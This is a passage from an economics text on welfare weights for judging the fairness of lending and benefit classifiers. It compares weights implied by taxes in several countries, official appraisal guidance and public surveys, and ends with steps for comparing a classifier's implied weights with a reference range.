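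These weights are mild. Suppose that "poor" means $20,000 and "rich" means $160,000. With logarithmic utility, the utilitarian ratio for these incomes is 8. A planner who uses a ratio of 2 instead counts the richer person's utility 4 times as heavily as the poorer person's, and a planner who uses 1.5 counts it more than 5 times as heavily. In the power formula, these ratios correspond to an η of only 0.2 to 0.33.

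Hendren uses his weights to update an old test of efficiency, not to express a view of what people deserve. The test, due to Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers. When taxes affect behaviour, compensation has a cost, and the weights measure it. A dollar of gain to the poor counts as much as $1.50 to $2 of gain to the rich because a government could turn one into the other by making taxes less progressive.

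This gives an assessor a test that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Suppose a lender could change its classifier so that poorer applicants gain $1,000 in total and richer ones lose $1,200. The tax system would have to take $1,500 to $2,000 from the rich to help the poor as much, so changing the classifier is cheaper. If the richer applicants would lose $2,500, taxes would be the better way to help. The test applies only to differences in income, so it can't show whether a lender should favour one of two applicants who earn the same.

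### Taxes on goods in Norway

Hu and Chen's first example of weights from current policy was Norway's sales taxes. Christiansen and Jansen (1978) estimated the weights implied by those taxes in *Implicit Social Preferences in the Norwegian System of Indirect Taxation*, mainly using a 1973 survey of Norwegian households' purchases.

Taxes on goods carry information about weights because rich and poor people buy different things. Take a government that taxes food and wine, with invented figures. Raising one more krone from food would cost consumers 1.10 kroner, of which the poorer half of households would bear 0.66 and the richer half 0.44. Raising one more krone from wine would cost consumers 1.40, split 0.28 and 1.12. (The cost exceeds one krone because people buy less of what the government taxes, so the rate has to rise further.) In unweighted kroner, the government should tax food more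 and wine less. If it leaves both taxes where they are, and they are optimal, the weighted costs must be equal:

0.66 × poorer weight + 0.44 × richer weight = 0.28 × poorer weight + 1.12 × richer weight

The poorer half's weight is therefore 1.8 times the richer half's. If the richer half has twice the income, η is about 0.84. Christiansen and Jansen estimated this elasticity for Norway, weights for different households, and the adjustments for household size that the taxes implied.

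A government may also tax wine because drinking does harm. Suppose it thinks each krone it raises from wine also prevents 0.30 kroner of harm. The net cost of the wine tax is then 1.10, the same as for food, and equal weights fit both taxes perfectly. Christiansen and Jansen therefore also estimated an implied value for social costs. The estimate of the weights then depends on having enough different goods to separate concern for the poor from concern about harm, much as the weights inferred from PROGRESA depended on separating need from gains.

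### Negative weights in France

In *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences*, Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012) applied the method to the whole French system of taxes and benefits. They used the marginal tax rates and the distribution of incomes before and after redistribution to solve for the social welfare function that would make those rates optimal. Under some plausible assumptions about how strongly people's work responds to taxes, the richest taxpayers have negative weights.

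A negative weight means that the government would consider it an improvement for rich people to lose money even if nobody gained any. In the earlier table, the weight is negative whenever the tax rate is above the revenue-maximizing rate. With a top rate of 60% and e = 0.5, the government could cut the rate, collect more money and leave top earners better off. Any planner who accepts the Pareto principle would accept such a cut.

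Presumably few French officials would describe their aims this way. They more likely believed that top earners respond less to taxes than assumed here. If e is 0.25, the weight at 60% is positive, at 0.44. We can't distinguish the two cases from the tax schedule alone, so a negative weight is best read as a warning that part of the planner model is wrong, either the assumed response or the assumption that someone was maximising social welfare.

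Comparisons between countries are especially prone to this problem, because the underlying studies may estimate people's responses in different ways. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) reduces the problem by estimating responses consistently for 17 EU countries and the United States, using the same data for responses and incomes. It concentrates on the choice between payments to people in low-paid work and traditional benefits.

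### Middle incomes in the Netherlands

Dutch parties have their programmes costed in unusual detail before elections. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) uses this information to calculate the weights that each party's proposals implied at every income level.

All the parties gave more weight to middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. The weights rise with income before they fall, a pattern that no utilitarian, prioritarian or maximin theory supports. Saez and Stantcheva's libertarian weights rise with tax paid, but they wouldn't fall close to zero for the rich.

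A welfare state with generous benefits can imply low weights on the working poor. In an invented example, a government considers paying 1,000 low-paid workers an extra €100 a year each. The payments would cost €100,000, but they would persuade five people to leave benefits for work, saving €8,000 each, so the net cost would be about €60,000. If the government doesn't make the payments, and its policy is optimal, the weight on low-paid workers must be no more than 0.6. More generous benefits increase the saving when someone leaves them, which lowers the implied weight on low-paid workers. People who remain on benefits may still have a high weight.

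The parties' weights also differed little from those implied by the existing tax system, which Jacobs and colleagues call a strong status quo bias. An assessor looking for several independent sets of reference weights would therefore get close to the same set from parties of the left and right. In an earlier version of the paper, Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016) attribute the pattern to political economy and see it as part of the reason middle-income groups can lower their own taxes at the expense of people with higher and lower incomes.

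### American weights over time

If taxes reveal what a society values, the weights should be fairly stable, or should change when values do. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, tested the method on American tax policy from 1979 to 2010, seeking weights to measure the welfare losses from unequal growth and recessions. They concluded that the results either undermine the method's moral relevance or contradict assumptions that economists routinely make when evaluating welfare.

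A rough calculation with the top federal income tax rate on wages shows how one can end up in this position. It holds *a* at 1.5 and leaves out all other taxes.

| Year | Top rate on wages | Weight if e = 0.25 | Weight if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 1988 | 28% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 2010 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With e = 0.5, the weight on a top earner's dollar almost tripled between 1979 and 1988. Americans' views of the rich may have changed that much, but officials may instead have changed their estimate of e. If they believed that e was 0.25 in 1979 and 0.64 in 1988, the weight was 0.63 in both years. The argument at the time that lower tax rates would lead people to work and invest more was about e.

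The method also assumes that governments maximise a weighted sum of people's gains, but some may have a different aim. *The Promise of Positive Optimal Taxation* (Weinzierl, 2012) argues that many people want taxes to reflect, at least in part, the older principle of equal sacrifice, under which everyone should lose the same amount of utility. With logarithmic utility, this means that everyone pays the same percentage of their income, however they respond to taxes. Applying the inverse-optimum formula to such a tax would still give a set of weights, but they would change with every new estimate of e, even though e played no part in choosing the tax.

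### Weights that governments write down

Using weights from official guidance avoids having to guess what a policy was for. In the February 2026 edition of the Green Book, HM Treasury applies the power formula to a group's median income, with the national median as the reference income and η = 1.3. Officials must first adjust both incomes for household size and composition, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same money. They must also show the weighted results next to the unweighted ones. The Treasury doesn't require weights in every appraisal, but it expects detailed analysis of the effects on different groups' welfare when redistribution is one of the aims or when the distributional effects are very large. The housing ministry, MHCLG, regards weights as most relevant to policies that help people on low incomes more than others, and wants officials to state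 clearly their judgment about the size of the weights.

The Treasury took the 1.3 from a review of international evidence on how fast the marginal utility of income falls, so η equals ε and the formula gives the poor no extra weight beyond that. An assessor who uses the Green Book as a reference and works in utility weights is therefore comparing the classifier with equal weights.

The figure may soon change. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the plausible range at 1 to 1.5. They recommended 1.25 both for these weights and for discounting future benefits, where the Treasury has used 1. The parameter matters in discounting because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. When it published the review in June 2026, the Treasury said in *Green Book Review 2025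 One year on* (2026) that it would consider the findings and update its guidance where necessary.

American federal agencies had official weights for a much shorter time. Circular A-4 is their guidance for analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. In November 2023 the White House budget office, OMB, replaced its 2003 version with one that allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, with η set at 1.4. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the new version was to apply to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most other final rules from January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded it that same January (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). Agencies went back to the 2003 version, which calls for a description of distributional effects but has no formula for weights.

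The next table compares the official values and the ends of Freeman and Groom's range, for groups at different multiples of the median income.

| η | Quarter of the median | Half | Twice | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low end of the range) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 (recommended for the UK) | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 (Green Book, February 2026) | 6.1 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
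| 1.4 (US circular, rescinded) | 7.0 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 (high end of the range) | 8.0 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The three official values lead to similar weights except at very low incomes, so whether the Treasury adopts 1.25 will hardly matter to someone assessing a lender. The American withdrawal matters more because it removed the authority behind 1.4, though it came with no evidence that marginal utility falls more slowly than 1.4 implies. An assessor can still use 1.4 as an estimate of ε, but can't present it as United States government policy.

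Weights of this kind have to be applied to whoever ends up with the money. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (Department for Transport, 2026) looks at how benefits pass from one market into others. For instance, a new rail line may raise rents near its stations, which passes some of the commuters' gain to their landlords. Rent support allocated by a classifier could also pass to landlords. If landlords respond to a £100 payment by raising the rent by £40, a tenant on half the median income gains only £60. The tenant's Green Book weight of 2.5 then applies to that £60, and the landlord's own weight applies to the other £40.

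### Official weights against tax-based ones

If a government believed its official weights and set its taxes optimally, those weights would match the ones implied by its taxes. It would keep transferring money from the rich to the poor until the cost of a further transfer equaled the value it placed on that transfer.

Britain's official weights can be roughly compared with the weights its taxes imply. The Green Book gives someone with eight times the median income a weight of 0.07 relative to the median. Relative to the population average, the weight is lower still, because the large weights on low incomes pull the average above 1. The top marginal rate on British wages is about 54%, counting national insurance contributions from both the employee and the employer. With a = 1.5 and e = 0.25, that rate implies a weight of 0.56 on top earners, at least eight times the official figure. With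 e = 0.5, it implies 0.12, which is close to the official figure. So, depending again on e, British taxes may give top earners far more weight than the government's own appraisal rules do, or roughly the same weight.

Hendren's US estimate, in which the ratio of poor to rich weights is at most 2, is harder to reconcile with the circular's elasticity of 1.4, which would give a ratio of 18 for an eightfold difference in income. An assessor who compares a classifier with "public policy" in the United States must therefore specify which policy. A lender that weighted a poor applicant's dollar five times as heavily as a rich applicant's would be more redistributive than the tax code but much less so than the 2023 circular.

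### Power, error and constraint

The obvious objection to tax-based weights is that taxes don't come from anyone's considered view of fairness. The Dutch results strongly support this objection. If middle-income voters decide elections, parties will compete for them, and those voters will get high weights. Jacobs and colleagues themselves call the weights political and explain them by political economy instead of ethics.

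The French results suggest that mistakes about e have the same effect on the weights as dislike of the rich. Governments also face limits that the formula leaves out. They may not be able to observe what they want to tax, or to quickly change a system that millions of people have planned around. A government that wanted a 60% top rate but could get only 45% through parliament would appear to have chosen 45%.

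The usual reply is to drop the claim that the policy is optimal. Bourguignon and Spadaro describe their method as turning the question of whether a tax system is optimal into one about the shape of the social welfare function behind it, and whether that function has elementary properties such as positive weights. On this reading, the weights describe what someone would have to believe to defend the policy, regardless of who made it or why. If a Dutch party says it puts the poorest first but its programme gives more weight to middle-income groups, it has a discrepancy to address. It can dispute the estimate of how people respond to taxes or name the constraint that stopped it from doing more, both of which others can check, or it can change the programme.

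The reply works well for criticising tax policy. It is much less useful to someone who needs a standard for judging a lender, because weights can be open to challenge without having survived one. Suppose a Dutch bank's classifier favoured middle-income applicants over the poorest. Its implied weights would match those of every party in the study, but this would show only that the bank and the politicians favoured the same people. The low weights on the rich are no safer as a standard, since they may reflect only the small number of rich voters.

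Tax-based weights seem more useful when a public agency runs the classifier, because citizens can reasonably expect a government to be consistent, or at least to explain why it isn't. If a city's rent-support classifier values a poor household's dollar less than the tax system does, the city is partly undoing what the tax system does, and this is a fair criticism whether or not the taxes are just. Official weights are even better for this purpose, because a government can't easily disown weights it has published. A private bank has made no such commitment, and it may reasonably reply that helping the poor is the job of the tax system. Hendren's cost estimates help assess that reply, because leaving the job to the tax system wastes money if changing the bank's classifier would help poor applicants more cheaply than taxes could.

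## Reference weights from surveys and experiments

An assessor who doubts that taxes reflect anyone's view of fairness can ask people directly how much a gain to one person should count compared with the same gain to another. Economists have asked this in several ways, and the answers depend heavily on the method. The weights usually favor worse-off people mildly when respondents decide whether to move money from one person to another, and much more strongly when they choose between whole societies or take gambles on other people's behalf.

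### Transfers between two people

Suppose one person lives on $15,000 a year after tax and another on $60,000. Would you take $700 from the richer person to give $300 to the poorer one? This is one of the opening questions in Capozza and Srinivasan's (2025) plan for a new version of *Who Should Get Money?*, a study of Americans' welfare weights. If you would only just agree, you value the $300 gain and the $700 loss equally, so a dollar to the richer person counts 300/700, or 0.43, times as much as a dollar to the poorer one. In the power formula, this corresponds to an η of about 0.6.

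For the original *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) recruited 3,957 people. Most of them made decisions about real recipients, whose after-tax incomes ranged from $8,000 to $500,000 and who each started with $1,500 from the researchers. A participant might choose between taking $500 from the richer person and giving all of it to the poorer one, or taking $1,375 and giving the poorer one only $625. Someone who finds these equally good values an extra $125 for the poorer person as much as an extra $875 for the richer one, so the richer person's weight is 0.14 times the poorer person's. The researchers then picked one participant at random and carried out one of that person's choices.

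The average η was 0.34, so a dollar to someone with twice the income counts 0.79 times as much, and a dollar to someone with eight times the income counts about half as much. Capozza and Srinivasan give 0.66 for twice the income, apparently by subtracting 0.34 from 1, a shortcut that works only for small differences in income. About 65% of participants favoured poorer recipients overall, and 35% favoured richer ones. The average η was about 0.24 lower among Republicans than among other participants, and about 0.16 lower among people with above-median incomes than among the rest.

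These weights are steeper than those behind American policy. Capozza and Srinivasan fitted the same formula to Hendren's tax-based weights and got an η of 0.10. His ratios at the two incomes assumed earlier fit a higher η, between 0.2 and 0.33. The weights implied by American transfer programmes gave 0.27. For the public, they use a range of 0.3 to 0.6, taken from the medians in three of the experiment's eight versions. They calculate that with weights in that range, the best marginal tax rates would average 41% to 53%, while the actual average is 28%.

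The eight versions produced very different results.

| Version of the experiment | Average η |
|---|---|
| Richer person loses, poorer person gains | 0.37 |
| Same final amounts, described as gains to both | 0.51 |
| Loss version, with every comparison to someone on $500,000 instead of $70,000 | 0.10 |
| Gain version, with every comparison to someone on $500,000 | 0.14 |
| Loss version repeated a year later with a new sample | 0.53 |
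| Same, with hypothetical money | 0.76 |
| Participants see income brackets, not exact incomes | 0.07 |
| Brackets, and participants might receive the money themselves | 0.46 |

Describing the same amounts as two gains raised η from 0.37 to 0.51, probably because participants disliked taking money from anyone. Comparing everyone with a person on $500,000 lowered it sharply. Part of that drop comes from the design, since even the most egalitarian answers possible in that version give an η of only 0.57, compared with 2.25 in the $70,000 version. The fall from 0.53 to 0.07 is harder to explain. Both groups decided about other people's money, but one saw exact incomes and the other saw brackets, a difference that shouldn't matter much to someone with settled views. The overall average of 0.34 therefore depends partly on how many people the researchers assigned to each version.

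Even the higher figures are well below ε, the rate at which the value of a dollar falls with income. If ε is 1.61, Acland and Greenberg's central estimate, an η of 0.34 means the public counts the utility of a person with twice the income about 2.4 times as heavily. Few participants would say they meant this. They may have thought that a dollar does nearly as much good at $60,000 as at $30,000, or that the richer person had earned the higher income.

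### Ratings of life satisfaction

A survey can avoid the question of what money is worth by asking about wellbeing directly. For *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents first rated their satisfaction with their own lives from 0 to 10 and read a short summary of how other people in the UK answer. In the main question, they judged how much it matters to raise another person's score by one point from each level of the scale. The researchers fixed the value of a rise from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents set a slider between 0 and 100 for each higher step. The medians were as follows.

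| Rise in life satisfaction | Median value |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) |
| 3 to 4 | 83 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina then fitted the prioritarian formula, in which a person's utility weight is their utility to the power of −γ. They estimated inequality aversion, γ, at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013, so social welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of everyone's satisfaction. As an example, they compared two policies that cost the same. One raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and the other raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second policy produces 50% more unweighted points, but with the survey's weights the first is worth 100,000 and the second 75,000.

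Many respondents struggled with the task. γ was −0.10 among the 21% who said afterwards that the questions made no sense to them, and 0.61 among the 27% who said that the questions made complete sense. It was −0.09 among the 16% who found the task very difficult, and 0.51 among those who found it very easy. The people who struggled tended to give every step the same value, which produces a γ of zero whatever they think about inequality. Layard and Oparina therefore suspect that 0.48 is too low for the public as a whole.

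The design may also have pushed the figure up. The lowest step was already set at 100, the top of the scale, so respondents couldn't rate a gain to a happier person above it, and they may have taken the 100 as a hint that the other values should be lower. We can't tell which of these influences was stronger.

Inequality aversion also varied between groups. It was 0.53 among people who rated their own lives at 2 or below and 0.14 among those who chose 10, and it was 0.55 among adults under 35 and 0.36 among those aged 55 or over. Respondents with household incomes of £60,000 or more had a higher value (0.54) than those with less than £20,000 (0.44), whereas richer participants in the American experiment were less inclined to favour the poor. The results may differ because rich people find it easier to be egalitarian about happiness than about money.

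These are utility weights, and they don't fit well with the transfer results. If people gave more weight to the utility of the worse off, and richer people were happier on average, η would have to be greater than ε, but the estimates of η from the transfer studies are far below ε.

### Whole societies and gambles

Another approach is to ask people to choose between two imaginary societies, one richer on average and the other more equal. Suppose that in one society half the people have $20,000 and half have $60,000, while in the other everyone has $30,000. The equal society has an average income $10,000 lower, so a person who prefers it must have an η of at least 2. A person with an η of 1 would choose the equal society only if everyone in it had at least about $34,600. Layard and Oparina report that studies of this kind usually find values from 1 to over 3, whereas studies of transfers usually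 find 0.1 to 0.5.

Researchers can also ask people about hypothetical gambles. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) described five lives to 300 UK adults, who typically rated them 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for life satisfaction. (In the published version, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the sample quasi-representative.) Respondents then imagined themselves as policymakers. One policy might give everybody the life rated 6, while another might raise most people to 8 and lower the rest to 4. The researchers told respondents that the policy would affect them too, "though you don't yet know whether you will benefit or be negatively affected".

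The risk of the worse outcome began at one in two. Whenever a respondent refused the gamble, the researchers offered it again at a lower risk, down to one in a million. A person who is indifferent when one in five would fall must weigh the fall four times as heavily as the rise, because four people rise for each one who falls. The median ratio was 4.0 in the gambles that did not involve death, and 2.2 in similar medical gambles about the respondent's own life.

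If a ratio of 4 applies at every level and a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a rise from 4 to 6 is worth 25, one from 6 to 8 about 6, and one from 8 to 10 less than 2. Layard and Oparina make this comparison and put the last rise at more than 50 in their own survey. Combining the answers of Cooper's respondents in other ways gives 7.4 or 12.8 for the last rise. In the prioritarian formula, the three values from Cooper's respondents correspond to a γ of about 1.8 to 3.5, several times Layard and Oparina's 0.48.

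Part of this aversion probably arises because people tend to overestimate very small risks. One standard correction assumes that a chance of one in a million feels like one in 500. Cooper and colleagues tested how this correction affects the amount of satisfaction people would give up for complete equality. Without the correction, their policymaker gambles imply that people would accept a UK average 0.9 to 1.8 points below the actual 7.45. With it, the largest sacrifice was about 0.7 points.

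### Why the answers differ so much

| Method | What people compare | Inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers between two people | Income | about 0.1 to 0.5 (η) |
| Transfers in Capozza and Srinivasan's experiment | Income | 0.3 to 0.6 (η) |
| Choices between societies | Income | 1 to over 3 (η) |
| Ratings in Layard and Oparina's survey | Life satisfaction | 0.48 (γ) |
| Gambles in Cooper and colleagues' survey | Life satisfaction | about 1.8 to 3.5 (γ) |

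People seem far more egalitarian when they choose between whole distributions than when they judge one person's gain against another's. This pattern appears in the figures for both income and life satisfaction, although they measure different things. Differences between samples can't fully explain it, because Layard and Oparina cite the same study, by the economists Pirttilä and Uusitalo, for both the low and the high range of the income figures.

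Suppose someone prefers the society in which everyone has $30,000. With an η of 2, a dollar to a person on $20,000 counts nine times as much as a dollar to a person on $60,000. To be consistent, this respondent should agree to take $1,000 from the richer person even if only $112 reached the poorer one. Many people who would choose the equal society would surely refuse, probably for several reasons.

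In the transfer question, an identifiable person loses money, and most of it never reaches the recipient. In the imaginary society, nobody loses anything they already have, and the $10,000 drop in average income doesn't fall on any particular person. Capozza and Srinivasan's results with gains and losses suggest that this difference matters, but the gain and loss versions differ by only 0.14, which is too small to account for much of the gap.

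People who picture themselves living in a society also worry about ending up poor there, so their answers mix a dislike of inequality with a dislike of risk. Cooper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the two, but 73% of their respondents were more averse to inequality than to risks in their own lives. Fear of a bad outcome for oneself therefore can't fully explain the aversion to inequality. People may be more careful with other people's lives than with their own.

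Finally, respondents may think that inequality causes crime or distrust, which is a reason to prefer an equal society but has little bearing on how much any one person's dollar should count. A single transfer between two strangers would hardly affect either. In real life the richer person may also have worked for the money and already paid tax on it, while the incomes in an imaginary society have no such history. It isn't clear how much each of these reasons contributes.

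### Votes on taxes

In the laboratory, researchers can let people vote on taxes that they will actually pay. In an invented example, three participants have earned $10, $30 and $50, and must choose between a tax of $6 each and one that takes nothing from the lowest earner, $6 from the middle earner and $15 from the highest. The middle earner pays $6 either way, so their vote depends only on how they weigh the other two participants' interests. Under the second tax the poorest participant is $6 better off and the richest is $9 worse off, so a middle earner who votes for it gives a dollar for the richest less than two-thirds of the weight of a dollar for the poorest.

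In *Social Preferences and Tax Policy Design*, Ackert, Martinez-Vazquez and Rider (2007) had participants vote between tax structures to test whether people care about fairness as well as their own payoff. Participants cared about inequality, but they supported redistribution less as it wasted more money. This fits the transfer studies, in which waste is also easy to see.

### Hard work, taxes paid and luck

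All these methods describe people only by their income or satisfaction. The *Online Appendix for "Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory"*, by Saez and Stantcheva, reports a survey on what else people consider relevant. In December 2012, they asked about 1,100 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which of two people or families more deserved a $1,000 tax break.

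| Comparison | First deserves more | Equal | Second deserves more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 60 hours a week at $10 an hour, or 20 hours at $30 | 42.7% | 54.4% | 2.9% |
| Earns $50,000 and pays $15,000 in tax, or earns $40,000 and pays $5,000 | 54.8% | 37.3% | 7.9% |
| Earns $50,000 and pays $10,000 in tax, or earns $40,000 and pays $10,000 | 3.6% | 40.0% | 56.4% |
| Loves spending money, or is frugal, on the same income | 4.1% | 74.4% | 21.5% |

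A utilitarian would give the tax break to the person who loves spending, because she would enjoy it more. Only 4% of respondents agreed, and five times as many preferred the frugal person. So most people don't want weights to depend on how much a particular individual enjoys money. The answers about hours give some support to Fleurbaey and Maniquet's view that a low-paid person who works long hours has a stronger claim than a well-paid person who works few, although a small majority thought hours made no difference.

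Taken together, most respondents' answers to the two comparisons about tax fit neither utilitarianism nor libertarianism. The families in the second row have the same $35,000 left after tax, so a utilitarian should be indifferent, but most respondents chose the family that had paid more tax. The families in the third row pay the same tax, so a libertarian should be indifferent, but most respondents chose the family with less money left.

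To measure the balance between these concerns, Saez and Stantcheva showed respondents random pairs of families and estimated α in the intermediate formula from earlier, in which the weight falls with income after tax minus α times tax paid. The estimate was 0.37, so paying $1,000 more in tax had the same effect on how deserving a family seemed as having $370 less after tax. It was 0.17 for liberals and 0.77 for conservatives. If taxes had no effect on earnings, the best marginal tax rate would be 73% for the whole sample, 85% for liberals and 57% for conservatives. The estimate again depended on the choice of examples, and dropping the families with incomes of $1 million raised α to 0.58.

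Respondents drew sharper distinctions among people without work. Given four people who each received $15,000 a year in benefits, 57.5% ranked a disabled person as the most deserving of more, and 37.3% chose an unemployed person who was looking for a job. Only about 5% chose either of the two people who weren't looking.

People also care whether someone was lucky, but they find it hard to judge how much luck mattered. In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024) paired 2,400 online workers in contests for a prize. They then let 1,170 Americans divide each prize between the winner and the loser. In some pairs a coin flip might have decided the winner. In others each worker had a random multiplier, so the one with the higher multiplier could win despite completing fewer tasks. The Americans knew either the odds that a coin flip had decided the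 winner or the two multipliers, but not how many tasks each worker had completed.

They gave the loser an average of 27.6% of the prize when luck was a coin flip and 23.3% when it was a better multiplier. The gap was larger in how strongly they responded to luck. When the chance that the better worker had lost rose by ten percentage points, they gave the loser another 3.7 percentage points of the prize in the coin-flip contests but only 2.0 in the multiplier contests.

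The main reason seems to have been that participants underestimated the effect of small advantages. Most contests are close, so even a small multiplier changes the winner in many of them, and each further increase changes fewer additional results. Participants instead assumed that the effect was proportional to the size of the advantage. When Preuss and colleagues told them the actual chance that the better worker had won, the gap between the two kinds of luck shrank considerably. Someone judging loan applicants could easily make the same mistake about a slightly better school or a small gift from parents.

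### Public opinion as a standard of fairness

In Layard and Oparina's view, how much more a gain to the badly off should count is an ethical question without a scientific answer. Somebody has to choose the weights, and an assessor has no special authority to do so. Acland and Greenberg think judgments about extra concern for the poor should stay with democratically accountable decision-makers. A survey doesn't quite meet that requirement, because respondents aren't accountable to anyone and never have to work within a budget, but using one does at least keep the assessor's own politics out of the weights.

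Surveys also avoid two weaknesses of tax-based weights. They don't depend on an estimate of how strongly people respond to taxes, and they can count everyone's answer equally, whereas some groups have more influence over tax policy than others. Capozza and Srinivasan calculated that giving much more weight to the views of the richest tenth would close 44% to 58% of the gap between the public's weights and those in the American tax schedule. This shows how unequal the influence would have to be, but it doesn't prove that the rich captured tax policy, because the researchers chose the extra influence to fit the gap.

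The weights from their experiment also seem to reflect people's political views. They predicted participants' support for government redistribution about as well as party affiliation did. But about half of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other beliefs, chiefly that inequality harms society and that high taxes hurt the economy. The weights therefore don't measure only whose gains people think should count.

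The most serious objection is that a majority can be unfair. *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, lists racial antagonism among the likely reasons why demand for redistribution has stagnated despite rising inequality, though most of the evidence comes from the United States and other Western countries. Suppose white survey respondents gave black loan applicants a lower weight than white applicants. An assessor who used the survey as a standard would approve of a lender that discriminated to the same degree. Public opinion doesn't always disfavour minorities, and the Mexican residents surveyed in 2023 gave indigenous households a slightly higher weight. But whether a group deserves equal treatment shouldn't depend on the result of a survey.

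Asking only about income removes the most obvious version of the problem but not all of it, because people who associate poverty with a particular race may give poor people a low weight for that reason. Answers about deservingness can have the same problem. A respondent who ranks a welfare recipient last may be judging the person's effort, as intended, or may be thinking of a stereotype. To use such answers safely, an assessor would have to decide beforehand which reasons are acceptable, and that decision needs a moral argument that the survey can't provide.

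A more practical worry is that false beliefs about the economy distort people's answers, though they may do so less than one would expect. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) tested this in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* by giving randomly chosen Americans information about inequality and taxes. The information greatly changed what people thought about inequality but barely changed which policies they supported, partly because they didn't trust the government to help. Support for the estate tax, however, doubled when people learned how few estates pay it. Capozza and Srinivasan likewise found no sign that mistaken beliefs about tax levels, mobility or the number of poor people affected their participants' weights.

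Failure to understand the question is harder to deal with. Dropping the confused respondents from Layard and Oparina's survey would raise γ and make the measurement more careful, but it would also make the sample less representative, because the people who understood the question best tended to have more education. Capozza and Srinivasan planned a different remedy for their new version, in which some participants must first choose between the two final distributions of money and can't continue until that choice agrees with their decision about the transfer. The researchers also planned to ask everyone again after four weeks to see whether the weights last.

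Even respondents who understand everything may hold views that an assessor can't turn into consistent weights. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that many people reject the transfer principle, under which moving money from a richer person to a poorer one makes a distribution better, and that people care a great deal about where income differences come from. Saez and Stantcheva's respondents wanted weights that rise with tax paid, and Sher showed that such weights can be inconsistent when people respond to taxes.

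The assessor must then combine thousands of different answers. Layard and Oparina prefer the median because it reflects the view of the median voter, who should be decisive in a democracy. The median also limits the influence of extreme or careless answers, but for the same reason it does not reflect how strongly a minority feels. The choice moves the results of the two British surveys in opposite directions. Using the mean instead of the median raises Layard and Oparina's γ from 0.48 to 0.62. In Cooper and colleagues' survey, it cuts the sacrifice people would make for equality from 1.8 points to 0.9, before the correction for small risks.

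The mean weight also depends on which quantity is averaged. For example, a public might consist of three people, whose values of η are 0, 0.5 and 4, judging two loan applicants, one with eight times the income of the other. The median person weights the poorer applicant's dollar 2.8 times as heavily as the richer one's. Averaging the three values of η gives a ratio of 23. Averaging the three people's ratios gives 1,367, almost entirely because of the person whose η is 4. If each person instead divides 100 points between the applicants, averaging the points gives a ratio of 2.9.

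## Comparing implied with reference weights and revising the classifier

Theories, taxes and surveys give different reference weights, so an assessor has to compare the classifier's implied weights with a range. For two people with incomes of $20,000 and $160,000, the values of η in the previous sections imply that the poorer person's dollar counts anywhere from 1.2 to 512 times as much as the richer person's. A classifier can still fail the comparison if its implied weights lie outside this range or match only weights that few people would defend.

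### The comparison step by step

An assessor can proceed as follows.

1. Convert both sets of weights to the same unit. Dollar weights are usually easiest, because taxes, official guidance and surveys about money all supply them. To turn a utility weight into a dollar weight, multiply it by the marginal utility of money, and state the value of ε.
2. Put both sets on the same scale, for example by using ratios between two income groups.
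3. Write down the range of reference weights, and the source of each end, before calculating the implied weights.
4. Check whether the implied weights, which are usually bounds, overlap with the range.
5. Repeat the calculation with other measures of benefit, other values of ε and other estimates of risk.
6. Report which reference weights the decisions fit and which they conflict with.

The conversion can change the weights considerably. In an earlier example, a bank's decisions about several applicants implied that the richer group's utility counted between 7.25 and 14.4 times as much as the poorer group's. Since a dollar does the poorer group eight times as much good, a dollar to the poorer group counts between 8/14.4 and 8/7.25 times as much as a dollar to the richer group, or between 0.56 and 1.10. The whole interval is below 1.2, so these decisions conflict with even the mildest value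 of η.

Green Book weights are set relative to the weight at the median income, and tax-based weights relative to the population's average weight, so it is easy to mix the two scales by mistake. If the average Green Book weight were 2, a person on twice the median income would have a weight of 0.41 on the Green Book scale and about 0.2 on the tax-based scale. The ratio of two people's weights is the same on both scales.

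Choosing the range in advance matters because it is so wide that an assessor who has already seen the implied weights can nearly always find some theory or survey to support them.

The choice of benefit measure can reverse a result. From the PROGRESA data, Björkegren and colleagues conclude that a policymaker who cared only about school attendance should put richer households first, while one who cared only about consumption should favour indigenous households. In the Kenyan cash-transfer trial, Haushofer and colleagues found a conflict between helping the poorest and helping those who would gain most when they measured consumption, assets or income. The conflict disappeared when they used an index of food security, because the more deprived households gained more on that measure. The researchers suspect that the index reflected food per person, which understates gains in large households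 because every household received the same sum. The conflict returned when they measured total food consumption.

### The two loan applicants

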